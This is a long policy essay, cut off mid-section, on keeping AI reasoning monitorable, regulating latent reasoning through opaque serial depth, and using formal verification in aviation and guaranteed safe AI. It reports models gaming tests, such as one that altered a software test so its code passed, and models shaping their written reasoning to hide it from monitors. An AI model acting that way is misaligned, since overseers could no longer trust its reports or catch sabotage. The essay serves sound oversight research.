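Hard problems take more steps than a language model can perform in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the model's text to a scratchpad. The model works out part of the answer, writes it down, and uses what it wrote as input for the next part, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

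In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and 39 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, explain why readable reasoning helps oversight. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its text as working memory, so some of its reasoning appears there. People can usually understand this text because the model first learned from human writing and tends to keep using words in the ordinary way. Models also tend to write down reasoning they could have done without text, but this tendency is less dependable because further training could remove it.

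A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the company can block an action or examine it more closely. Models that exploited flaws in their training or obeyed malicious instructions on a website have often written down what they were doing, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. Someone who saw only the test result might have concluded that the code worked.

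The protection is incomplete. A model has to write down some of its reasoning on a hard task, but not necessarily the incriminating part. Some harmful actions may also take very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require extensive reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question.

### How latent reasoning would change this

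A model can reason without writing text if its developers feed the numbers from its last layer straight back into its first. This keeps far more information than writing a token does, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the last layer of a large model produces thousands of numbers. The model could work through many steps without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

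Researchers have already built small systems of this kind. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, cites Coconut, a 2024 Meta project which showed that a model could reason without turning its thoughts into words. Scribner also cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that sent each other numbers finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to try such systems, although the agents' results may not carry over to frontier models.

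In a less drastic change, called recurrent depth, the model runs the same layers several times before producing each token. It still writes text, but it can do more computation between tokens.

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra perform better but reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

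Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of this argument had co-written the 2025 paper. The paper suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and record their decision in the document they publish with the model. This suggestion was not binding, and the paper did not propose a ban.

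### Measuring opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures the longest run of sequential computation a system can do without producing readable text. Suppose a model with 100 layers needs 1,000 passes through those layers to solve a problem. If it writes text after every pass, its depth is about 100. If it loops internally and writes only the final answer, its depth is about 100,000 (1,000 × 100). Both versions do the same amount of work, but an overseer can check the first after each pass and the second only at the end.

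Counting layers is a rough method, because engineers do not agree on what counts as a layer in a new design. Redwood Research instead imagines the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers into one, and counts the longest chain of operations between readable points. For a standard transformer, this comes to roughly

depth = *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

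where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Logarithms appear because a circuit can add many numbers in pairs. Adding 16,384 numbers takes only 14 rounds, since each round halves how many are left.

If the 100-layer model uses 16,384 numbers for each token and reads about a million tokens (2²⁰), its depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. If it took 1,000 steps internally, its depth would be 9.3 million. Redwood Research found no open-source model with a readable chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models reason for longer by having them write more text.

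A company can calculate depth from a design before spending anything on training. No other safety property considered so far gives regulators a measurement this early. An inspector can test a credit scorecard or a harm detector only once it exists, and nobody can calculate LawZero's safety bound at all.

The calculation depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts output as readable if it uses tokens that the model learned from material people can understand, such as prose, code or images. Output does not count if developers have added new symbols without a human meaning, or changed the model so that its tokens stand for some other kind of data.

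### What the measure misses

Text can count as readable under this definition even if nobody can understand it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers whether or not people can follow its reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from legible English. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could also make the text misleading. Neither change would affect the architecture, so the 100-layer model would still have a depth of 9,300. Redwood Research accepted this weakness to get a measure that companies can calculate in advance.

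Depth also may not capture unreadable communication between models, because several agents that share part of their internal memory could exchange a lot of information while adding little to the longest chain of operations.

The measure sometimes gives a false alarm. Two open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have much more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning in Kimi-K3, but it attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth to a flaw in its own definition, because that depth comes from long chains of operations that do very little computation. A regulator who relied on the number alone would treat the two models alike.

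Depth measures how much unseen reasoning a design permits, not how much a particular model does or whether any of it is harmful. A regulator would need evidence about real models to judge whether greater depth makes them more dangerous.

### What the evidence shows so far

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. It described the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, and said that it was under significant pressure. Latent reasoning was among the sources of this pressure, along with models that store their memories as numbers instead of text and models that keep changing their own weights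 after release.

They were uncertain about each of these possibilities, but judged that oversight as a whole was likely to get worse unless somebody intervened. Methods for reading a model's internals were a promising backup but too immature to make up for the lost oversight.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, lists several questions on which the experts disagreed, two of which matter a great deal for a design rule. The first is whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text. If it works badly, companies will avoid it anyway, and a rule would achieve nothing. The second is whether it would be enough to watch what a model does and block or reverse suspicious actions. If so, losing the chain of thought would matter much less.

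The remaining disputes are over whether staged tests reveal how a model would really behave, and whether a model trained to be honest in tests would stay honest in real use. A regulator who planned to rely on tests instead of a design rule would need both resolved. UK AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

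By December, the institute had results from its own pre-release testing of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience.

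*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives results from a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. These times are estimates of how difficult the problems are for people, and the test used mathematics problems rather than sabotage tasks. But the nearly sevenfold increase means that fewer tasks now require a model to write out its working.

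The institute also found that recent models were better at controlling what their written reasoning contained when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The result therefore provides little evidence about what models do without such instructions.

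Redwood Research notes that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models. It says public evidence is consistent with the greater depth of Astra's reported design being an important reason, but it calls the cause unclear.

Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, is another possible explanation. In May, Taylor and colleagues had expected many of the properties that oversight relies on to erode as developers scaled up training and models became more capable, both of which can happen without a change of architecture.

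If recurrent depth caused most of Astra's gain, a rule against it could keep hard reasoning visible for some time. But if better pretraining caused most of the gain, chains of thought would become less informative even at companies that obeyed the rule. Both may have contributed, and no one can tell from Astra alone how much each did, because it differs from its predecessors in many ways.

### Banning the design or testing the result

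Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 paper, proposed an outcome rule instead of a ban on neuralese. Companies could use a model internally only if tests showed it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed.

Hubinger starts from the risk reports in which companies argue that their models are safe. He thinks their most important argument at present is that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed, and that this argument depends heavily on the chain of thought. He considers latent reasoning bad almost entirely to the extent that it undermines this argument. If better interpretability tools can make up for the missing text, he sees no reason to forbid the design.

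Under the rule, a company whose model failed could comply by improving its monitoring or interpretability tools, or by undoing the change that made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger did not expect a full ban to come first and suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement. He acknowledged that the hardest part would be deciding how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities.

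One participant replied that this difficulty was a reason to have a design rule as well. By the time a company can run the test, it has paid for the model, its staff have spent months on it, and it has strong reasons to release it. Every unclear result would lead to an argument about whether the testers had tried hard enough or whether an improved monitor was now good enough, and the company would tend to decide in favour of using the model. Going back to an older architecture would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the company would probably look for a cheaper partial fix. A company that has promised not to train such a model faces the decision earlier, when it has less to lose.

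The same participant argued that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers thought of. People who read chains of thought also notice things they were not looking for. A model that reasons in numbers might pass every test and seem safer than it was, because its overseers could not read its reasoning and notice such things.

The evidence of harm might also come too late, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose the first models of both the old and new designs can solve ten-minute problems without writing out their reasoning. With each generation, the old design improves by 20% and the new one doubles. A test of the first models would find no difference, but three generations later the old design would manage problems of about 17 minutes and the new one problems of 80 minutes. By then, the company might have built its hardware, software and research plans around the new design.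 These numbers are invented, but they show how a regulator who ran a sound test only once could misjudge a design.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to persuade a company to abandon a new design when there is clear evidence, rather than just a prediction, that it makes monitoring worse. The reply was that nobody could be confident of getting such evidence in time.

Each side has identified a real weakness in the other's proposal. Unlike a design rule, Hubinger's test would catch a readable model that had become dangerous for some other reason, such as better pretraining. But it relies on a company to judge its own model fairly when a failed test would cost it a great deal of money. Having an outside regulator run the test would reduce this conflict of interest, but the test still wouldn't cover unknown problems or show a slow trend any sooner.

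Other participants disagreed about whether a workable design rule was possible. One thought that terms such as neuralese were too vague for a regulator to enforce a rule consistently. Another distinguished between text that gradually becomes unreadable and architectures that allow unlimited unseen reasoning. This participant considered the first almost certain to be a problem, and the second less likely to become one but potentially much more dangerous. They thought a ban on the second was feasible because it has a precise mathematical definition.

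The participant who favoured a design rule also wanted to keep testing. Companies could commit both to avoiding latent reasoning and to passing a monitoring test, so that each commitment covered some of what the other missed. Another option was for companies to publish their monitoring results without having to reach a set score, since a pass mark would encourage them to choose methods that gave favourable results.

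### Disclosure before restriction

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report regularly on the opaque serial depth of their models and share what they know about how architectures and training methods affect monitoring. Outside experts would see the full results, run further experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

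The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. This is broader than most disclosure rules, which apply when a company releases a product. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built a product on it.

Companies guard their architectures closely, which makes their claims hard to verify. Redwood Research suggests that outside evaluators could check these claims without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, which would reveal little about how the model works. Interviews provide weaker evidence than an inspection and depend on enough employees knowing the whole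 design, but they could probably expose a false report about something as basic as whether a model reasons in text.

The proposal could also help separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining. Companies would measure how much a change improves a model's ability, both overall and without written reasoning. Suppose past models gained five points without written reasoning for every ten points they gained overall. Ordinary progress would not explain a new architecture that added ten points overall and twelve without written reasoning. Regulators have little other evidence that could show whether Astra's design is the cause.

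Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them was acceptable, and how it would trade performance against readability. The company would also disclose roughly how much it was investing in such architectures.

Developers already make some of these disclosures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning, how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company had published all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one frontier developer. A law requiring all four would therefore demand only disclosures that the industry has shown it can make.

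### The cost of staying readable

Delaney and colleagues, of the think tank IAPS, use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of using a design with readable reasoning when an unreadable one would perform as well for less money, or better for the same money. Every company might prefer that all of them keep their models' reasoning readable, but each may fear that its competitors will not.

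The extra cost of readable models determines what kind of agreement could work. If they cost only slightly more, companies might keep a voluntary promise to use them. If they cost much more, a government would have to require them by law, and it might worry that development would move abroad. Preserving readability would then take an international agreement, with a way to verify compliance.

Nobody knows how much performance a model loses by reasoning in readable form, and nobody can measure the loss until an unreadable model outperforms the best readable ones. When the IAPS researchers polled people who work on technical AI safety, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time of AGI, but the answers varied enormously. The poll was small and informal, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a regulator should not assume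 the loss is as minor as it seems to be for credit scorecards.

A restriction could also backfire if it lasted only a few years. Companies would keep accumulating computing power while it was in force. If the rule then collapsed, they could apply all that power to the newly permitted designs at once, and capabilities might jump just as the reasoning became unreadable. But those years would also give researchers time to study models whose reasoning they can still partly follow, and to develop tools for understanding models whose reasoning they cannot.

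Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that would be useful however large the tax turns out to be. They want developers to publish monitoring evaluations, governments to prepare ways to verify compliance with a possible future rule, and outside researchers to look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

Never training the chain of thought directly could also leave models less safe than they could be. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that such training could make a model much better behaved. A strict commitment against it might therefore preserve a useful warning signal but rule out a better safeguard.

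### Microsoft's call for legal limits

The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 December 2026, when Microsoft published a plan for AI safety legislation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that AI agents were starting to communicate with each other in neuralese. He also wrote that frontier companies were developing models that increasingly do "their reasoning internally rather than overtly expressing their reasoning steps".

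News reports differ on what Microsoft wants done about this. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the company wants neuralese banned. The subtitle describes a narrower restriction on systems that reason and communicate in numbers "without meaningful human oversight". A ban would be a design rule. The narrower restriction would permit latent reasoning if people could still oversee it, so it would require a test of whether they could. That requirement raises the same difficulties as Hubinger's proposal.

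Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release and to set graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research without meaningful human oversight. It also asks for legislation that gives governments the authority, in advance, to impose stronger measures on other capabilities if they become too dangerous. These measures would begin with requests for information and could end in restrictions on computing power. The paper's executive summary does not ask for a ban on latent reasoning.

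The summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Some of the coverage is less tentative. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists legal limits on these capabilities among the requests. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) gives one example, a ban on AI built to break encryption. That ban would restrict a capability and leave the choice of architecture to the developer.

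The white paper offers mainly a principle on unreadable reasoning. According to *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* (Faisal, 2026), the white paper argues that people cannot oversee what they cannot understand, and that AI systems should gain autonomy only if meaningful oversight is possible. It also concedes that readable reasoning has limits, because some advanced models have acted in ways that contradicted their statements.

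There is little evidence for Smith's claim that agents are beginning to use neuralese. Scribner notes that researchers have observed it in controlled experiments, but that Smith did not specify which agents were beginning to use it or how widespread this was. A regulator could not base a rule on Smith's statement alone. AISI's measurements are better evidence that oversight is getting harder, but they concern models that reason silently or control what they write, not agents that communicate with each other in numbers.

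Microsoft has gone further. Scribner reports that the company's draft code of conduct forbids its own models to use neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. This shows that at least one large company considers such a rule clear enough to adopt. It is weaker evidence of how much the rule would hold a company back, since the code is still a draft and Microsoft could change it if its competitors pulled ahead.

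### What a limit on depth would do

The US bills of 2026 avoid naming a design, but a legislature that wanted to restrict latent reasoning could set a maximum opaque serial depth. If the limit were 40,000, slightly more than twice the highest figure Redwood Research found among open models, existing models with readable reasoning would probably pass. The 100-layer model that takes 1,000 steps internally would have a depth of 9.3 million and would fail. The exact limit would hardly matter for a design so far above it, and the regulator could enforce the limit before training began.

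Recurrent depth is harder to regulate. The same model could run its layers four times before each token and reach 37,200, which is within the limit. A fifth run would take it to 46,500 and make it illegal, though nobody has evidence that the fifth run would make it dangerous. A stricter limit would cover more of these models but might also forbid ordinary ones with many layers. Redwood Research notes that even doubling a model's depth in this way would equal years of normal growth. If the reports about Astra are right, the design that started the dispute is in this middle range, where a regulator would most need to know how much each increase in depth reduces the chance of catching misbehaviour.

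A limit would also need to cover models that companies use only internally, as well as finished products. Redwood Research warns that a low-depth model might inherit some of the dangers of a deeper one if developers train it on the deeper model's output. A company could then sell only compliant models while training them on data from one whose reasoning is unreadable. The regulator could not discover that internal model by testing products, and companies currently have no general duty to disclose it.

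## Aircraft collision avoidance: proof in a closed task

Even with a limit on opaque serial depth, a regulator would not know what a network will do. For some small networks, researchers can prove that the output has a certain property for every input in a given range. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

Developers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table that matched sensor measurements to advice. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a concern because the specially certified computers on aircraft have limited memory. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes.

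Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers, with 300 units in total, connect the inputs to the outputs. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

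An inspector could in principle check every entry in a table, but a network also accepts all the values between those entries. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, because a fault could lie between the tested points.

### A property and its proof

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". They defined the situation with five inequalities:

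- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead)
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite)
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- other aircraft's speed of at least 960 feet per second

For every input that satisfies all five, the outputs must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right))

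The proof covers all 42 networks tested. The tests excluded three networks that are used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation.

The Reluplex method proves such a property by searching for an input that violates it. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total; if it is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. Specifying which units are on reduces the network to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called simplex can then determine whether any input violates the property.

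The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time. A network with only two units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it receives the distance *x* to another aircraft, in thousands of feet, and computes

*a* = max(0, 3 − *x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 1)

*y* = *a* − *b*

A positive *y* means "turn". The property to prove is that *y* is positive for every distance from 0 to 1.8, so the solver looks for a distance in that range where *y* is zero or less.

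| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Output | What a violation would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Not needed | *x* of at least 3, just to turn *a* off |
| On | Off | 3 − *x* | *x* of at least 3 |
| On | On | 4 − 2*x* | *x* of at least 2 |

None of these distances is in the range, so no violation exists and the property is proved. The first row rules out two combinations because *a* cannot be off anywhere in the range. If the range went up to 2, the last row would give a counterexample at *x* = 2, where the output is 0.

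Reluplex saves work in the same way on large networks. It starts with trial values that may break the on-off rule for some units, then repairs those units one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. After each split, it recalculates the range of values that other units can take, which often determines whether they are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the rest. Checking the head-on property for all 42 networks took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours.

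This shortcut doesn't always work. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their solver did not finish within the time allowed on one of their ten properties, which was that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that its five input numbers are correct. If a faulty sensor reports that an aircraft is 5,000 feet away when it is 1,700, the head-on property doesn't apply. Katz and colleagues partly addressed small errors by trying to prove, at five arbitrary points for one network, that slightly different inputs would produce the same advice. At three points, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advice. At the other two, they proved this only for changes of up to 0.025, and found changes within 0.05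 that altered it.

The proof also covers only one piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series. In the head-on property, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from no more than 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by only three degrees per second, so the correct advice would come too late to help much. The aircraft could therefore collide even if the network satisfies the property.

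Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the network and the aircraft's motion together. They divided the possible positions and speeds into small cells and worked backwards from the cells in which the aircraft collide to find which earlier situations could lead there. When this failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found cases in which the original system, without the cells, also let the aircraft collide. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which covered individual outputs, but a regulator who took them as evidence that the drone would avoid collisions would have been wrong.

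### When rounding breaks a proof

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact numbers, but computers round them. In the two-unit example, suppose the property covered every distance below 2. It would be true with exact numbers, because 4 − 2*x* is positive whenever *x* is less than 2. But a computer using the common 32-bit format would round a distance of 1.99999999 up to 2 and output 0, which is not positive.

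The solver also uses rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations if it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit rounding errors. A verifier had declared a trained network robust, meaning that small changes to an input could not alter its answer, but they efficiently found inputs that disproved the claim. They also built networks designed to make another kind of verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must allow for every rounding error in its own calculations and in the network's.

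That requires knowing how the network will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that a calculation's result can depend on how many digits the computer keeps and the order in which it does the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. A certificate might therefore not hold when the same network runs on a different chip. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error, or by certifying the network together with the hardware and software that run it.

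### Verification in 2026

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the contest, with a limit of about two minutes each. Reluplex had taken 50 hours on one of these problems. The three tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

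The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest classifies photographs, and the task was to prove that slightly altering some or all of an image's pixels would not change its classification. Other problems concerned whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical limits, and whether an estimate always moves in the right direction when an input changes.

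How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but each of those networks had only five inputs that could vary. The winning tool solved only 38 of 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers, a set deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. The contest also included two image classifiers that, like language models, are transformers. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make them verifiable.

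One set of problems, closer to chatbots than the others, used small classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout a region that contains several paraphrases of the sentence. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 regions and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers only the classifier, so it doesn't establish that the language model will place a new paraphrase inside the region.

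A regulator would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which made one such error. The runner-up made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

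Rounding also remains a problem for the judges. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a property only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Under the 2026 rules, an approximate counterexample no longer overturns a proof. But the judges still have to run the network on a particular computer, and a borderline case might come out differently on another.

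### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning that treat proof as one kind of evidence among several. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that developers should declare the conditions in which a system will operate and show that it works safely in them. They should also show that their training data represents those conditions, test the system's robustness and monitor it in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone independently checks every output.

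These are mostly outcome rules and rules about the development process. Formal methods can supply some of the evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* used them to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance, so a mistake would be less immediately dangerous than bad advice in flight.

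EASA's rules are unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and consultation closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had not responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. The agency is therefore considering more autonomous systems before finishing the rules for those that assist people.

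### Why proof works here

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range, so an engineer can write "close, directly ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. Nobody can describe every photograph of a stop sign by listing the permitted values of its pixels, so proofs about image classifiers usually cover only small changes to particular pictures. A network also cannot pass by behaving differently when tested, because the proof covers every input in the range.

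The physics is also well understood. Engineers can calculate where two aircraft will be a few seconds after a turn, which is how Bak and Tran found collisions that proofs about single outputs had missed. A regulator can therefore ask for a proof that covers the whole encounter, although the result depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft and its sensors.

Finally, everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, and the original table provides a standard for the advice itself. When Reluplex found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, Katz and colleagues could identify this as a fault to correct by retraining. Even so, not every specification was right the first time. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers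 later decided this was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

Retraining a network invalidates its old proofs, but checking all 186 properties again would take at most about six hours with the best current tools, so a regulator could reasonably require a recheck after every update. The regulator would not have to decide in advance whether neural networks are safer than tables, since a developer could use either if it met the specification. Similar proofs for general-purpose AI would require a specification for systems whose inputs and effects nobody can list.

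## Guaranteed safe AI and a British government programme: proof for open-ended behaviour

Engineers could prove things about ACAS Xu because they could write down every possible input and calculate where the aircraft would go. An AI system that runs a power grid or a supply chain will meet situations that nobody listed in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to extend proof to such open-ended behaviour. The 17 co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Yoshua Bengio. They count Bengio's work towards a predictor without goals as part of the same family of approaches.

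The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier determines whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The certificate may be a complete proof or only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

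Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give this much assurance. Testers spent months examining ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI works inside, because the verifier can check what the AI proposes to do. A regulator could therefore accept a network it can't interpret, but would have to judge the world model and the specification instead.

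### Checking a plan for a power grid

Suppose a town gets its electricity from one transmission line, solar panels and a battery. The line can safely carry 75 megawatts. Every half hour, an AI proposes how much power the battery should supply. The numbers are invented, but balancing a grid was one of the first uses that advocates of the framework suggested.

The world model is a short formula with two ranges:

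line load = demand − solar output − battery output

Engineers expect demand of 80 to 100 megawatts in the next half hour and solar output of 10 to 30 megawatts. They don't try to predict the exact values, so the model allows any combination within these ranges. The specification requires the line load to stay at or below 75 megawatts for every such combination.

If the AI proposes 20 megawatts from the battery, the highest possible load is 100 − 10 − 20 = 70, and the verifier approves the plan. The certificate contains this calculation and explains that no other combination is worse because the load rises with demand and falls with solar output. If the AI proposes 10 megawatts, the load could reach 80, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the case in which it fails so that the AI can try again.

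Engineers cannot always rule harm out completely. In the programme plan for a British research project, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification that limits its probability instead:

Pr(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

The limit means little without a stated time period. If it applied to each half hour separately, it would permit harm in nearly two of the 17,520 half hours in a year, on average. If it applied to a whole year, it would permit harm about once in 10,000 years.

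Each part of the design can fail separately. The world model fails if a heatwave pushes demand to 110 megawatts. The line then carries 80 megawatts and overloads, even though the proof is correct. The engineers could allow for demand of up to 130 megawatts, but the battery would then have to supply at least 45 megawatts. If it can supply only 40, the verifier will reject every plan, including many that would have worked. The model might also leave out a cause, such as a hacker who falsifies the solar readings.

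The specification fails if it permits something nobody wants. An AI that could also disconnect customers would keep the line well below its limit by cutting off the whole town. Engineers can add a rule that the town must have power, but they then need exceptions for emergencies and an order of priority for hospitals and homes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for safety may work well in normal conditions but break down once a capable AI searches for the best way to satisfy it.

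The verifier fails if its own software has a bug, or if the battery runs different software from the verified version. It might also take longer than half an hour to reach an answer. In the backup Dalrymple describes for this case, the verifier checks before each action that a simpler, proven controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the simpler controller takes over. In the town, this would mean never draining the battery so far that the old method of running the grid would no longer work.

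The framework ranks world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The lowest-ranked world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications range from the opinions of a panel of judges to a complete statement of what people might want in every context. The town's grid is in the middle of both scales, because experts can audit its world model and its specification is a handwritten rule about one danger.

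Proving that a chatbot will never give harmful advice is far harder. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else happens to them, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

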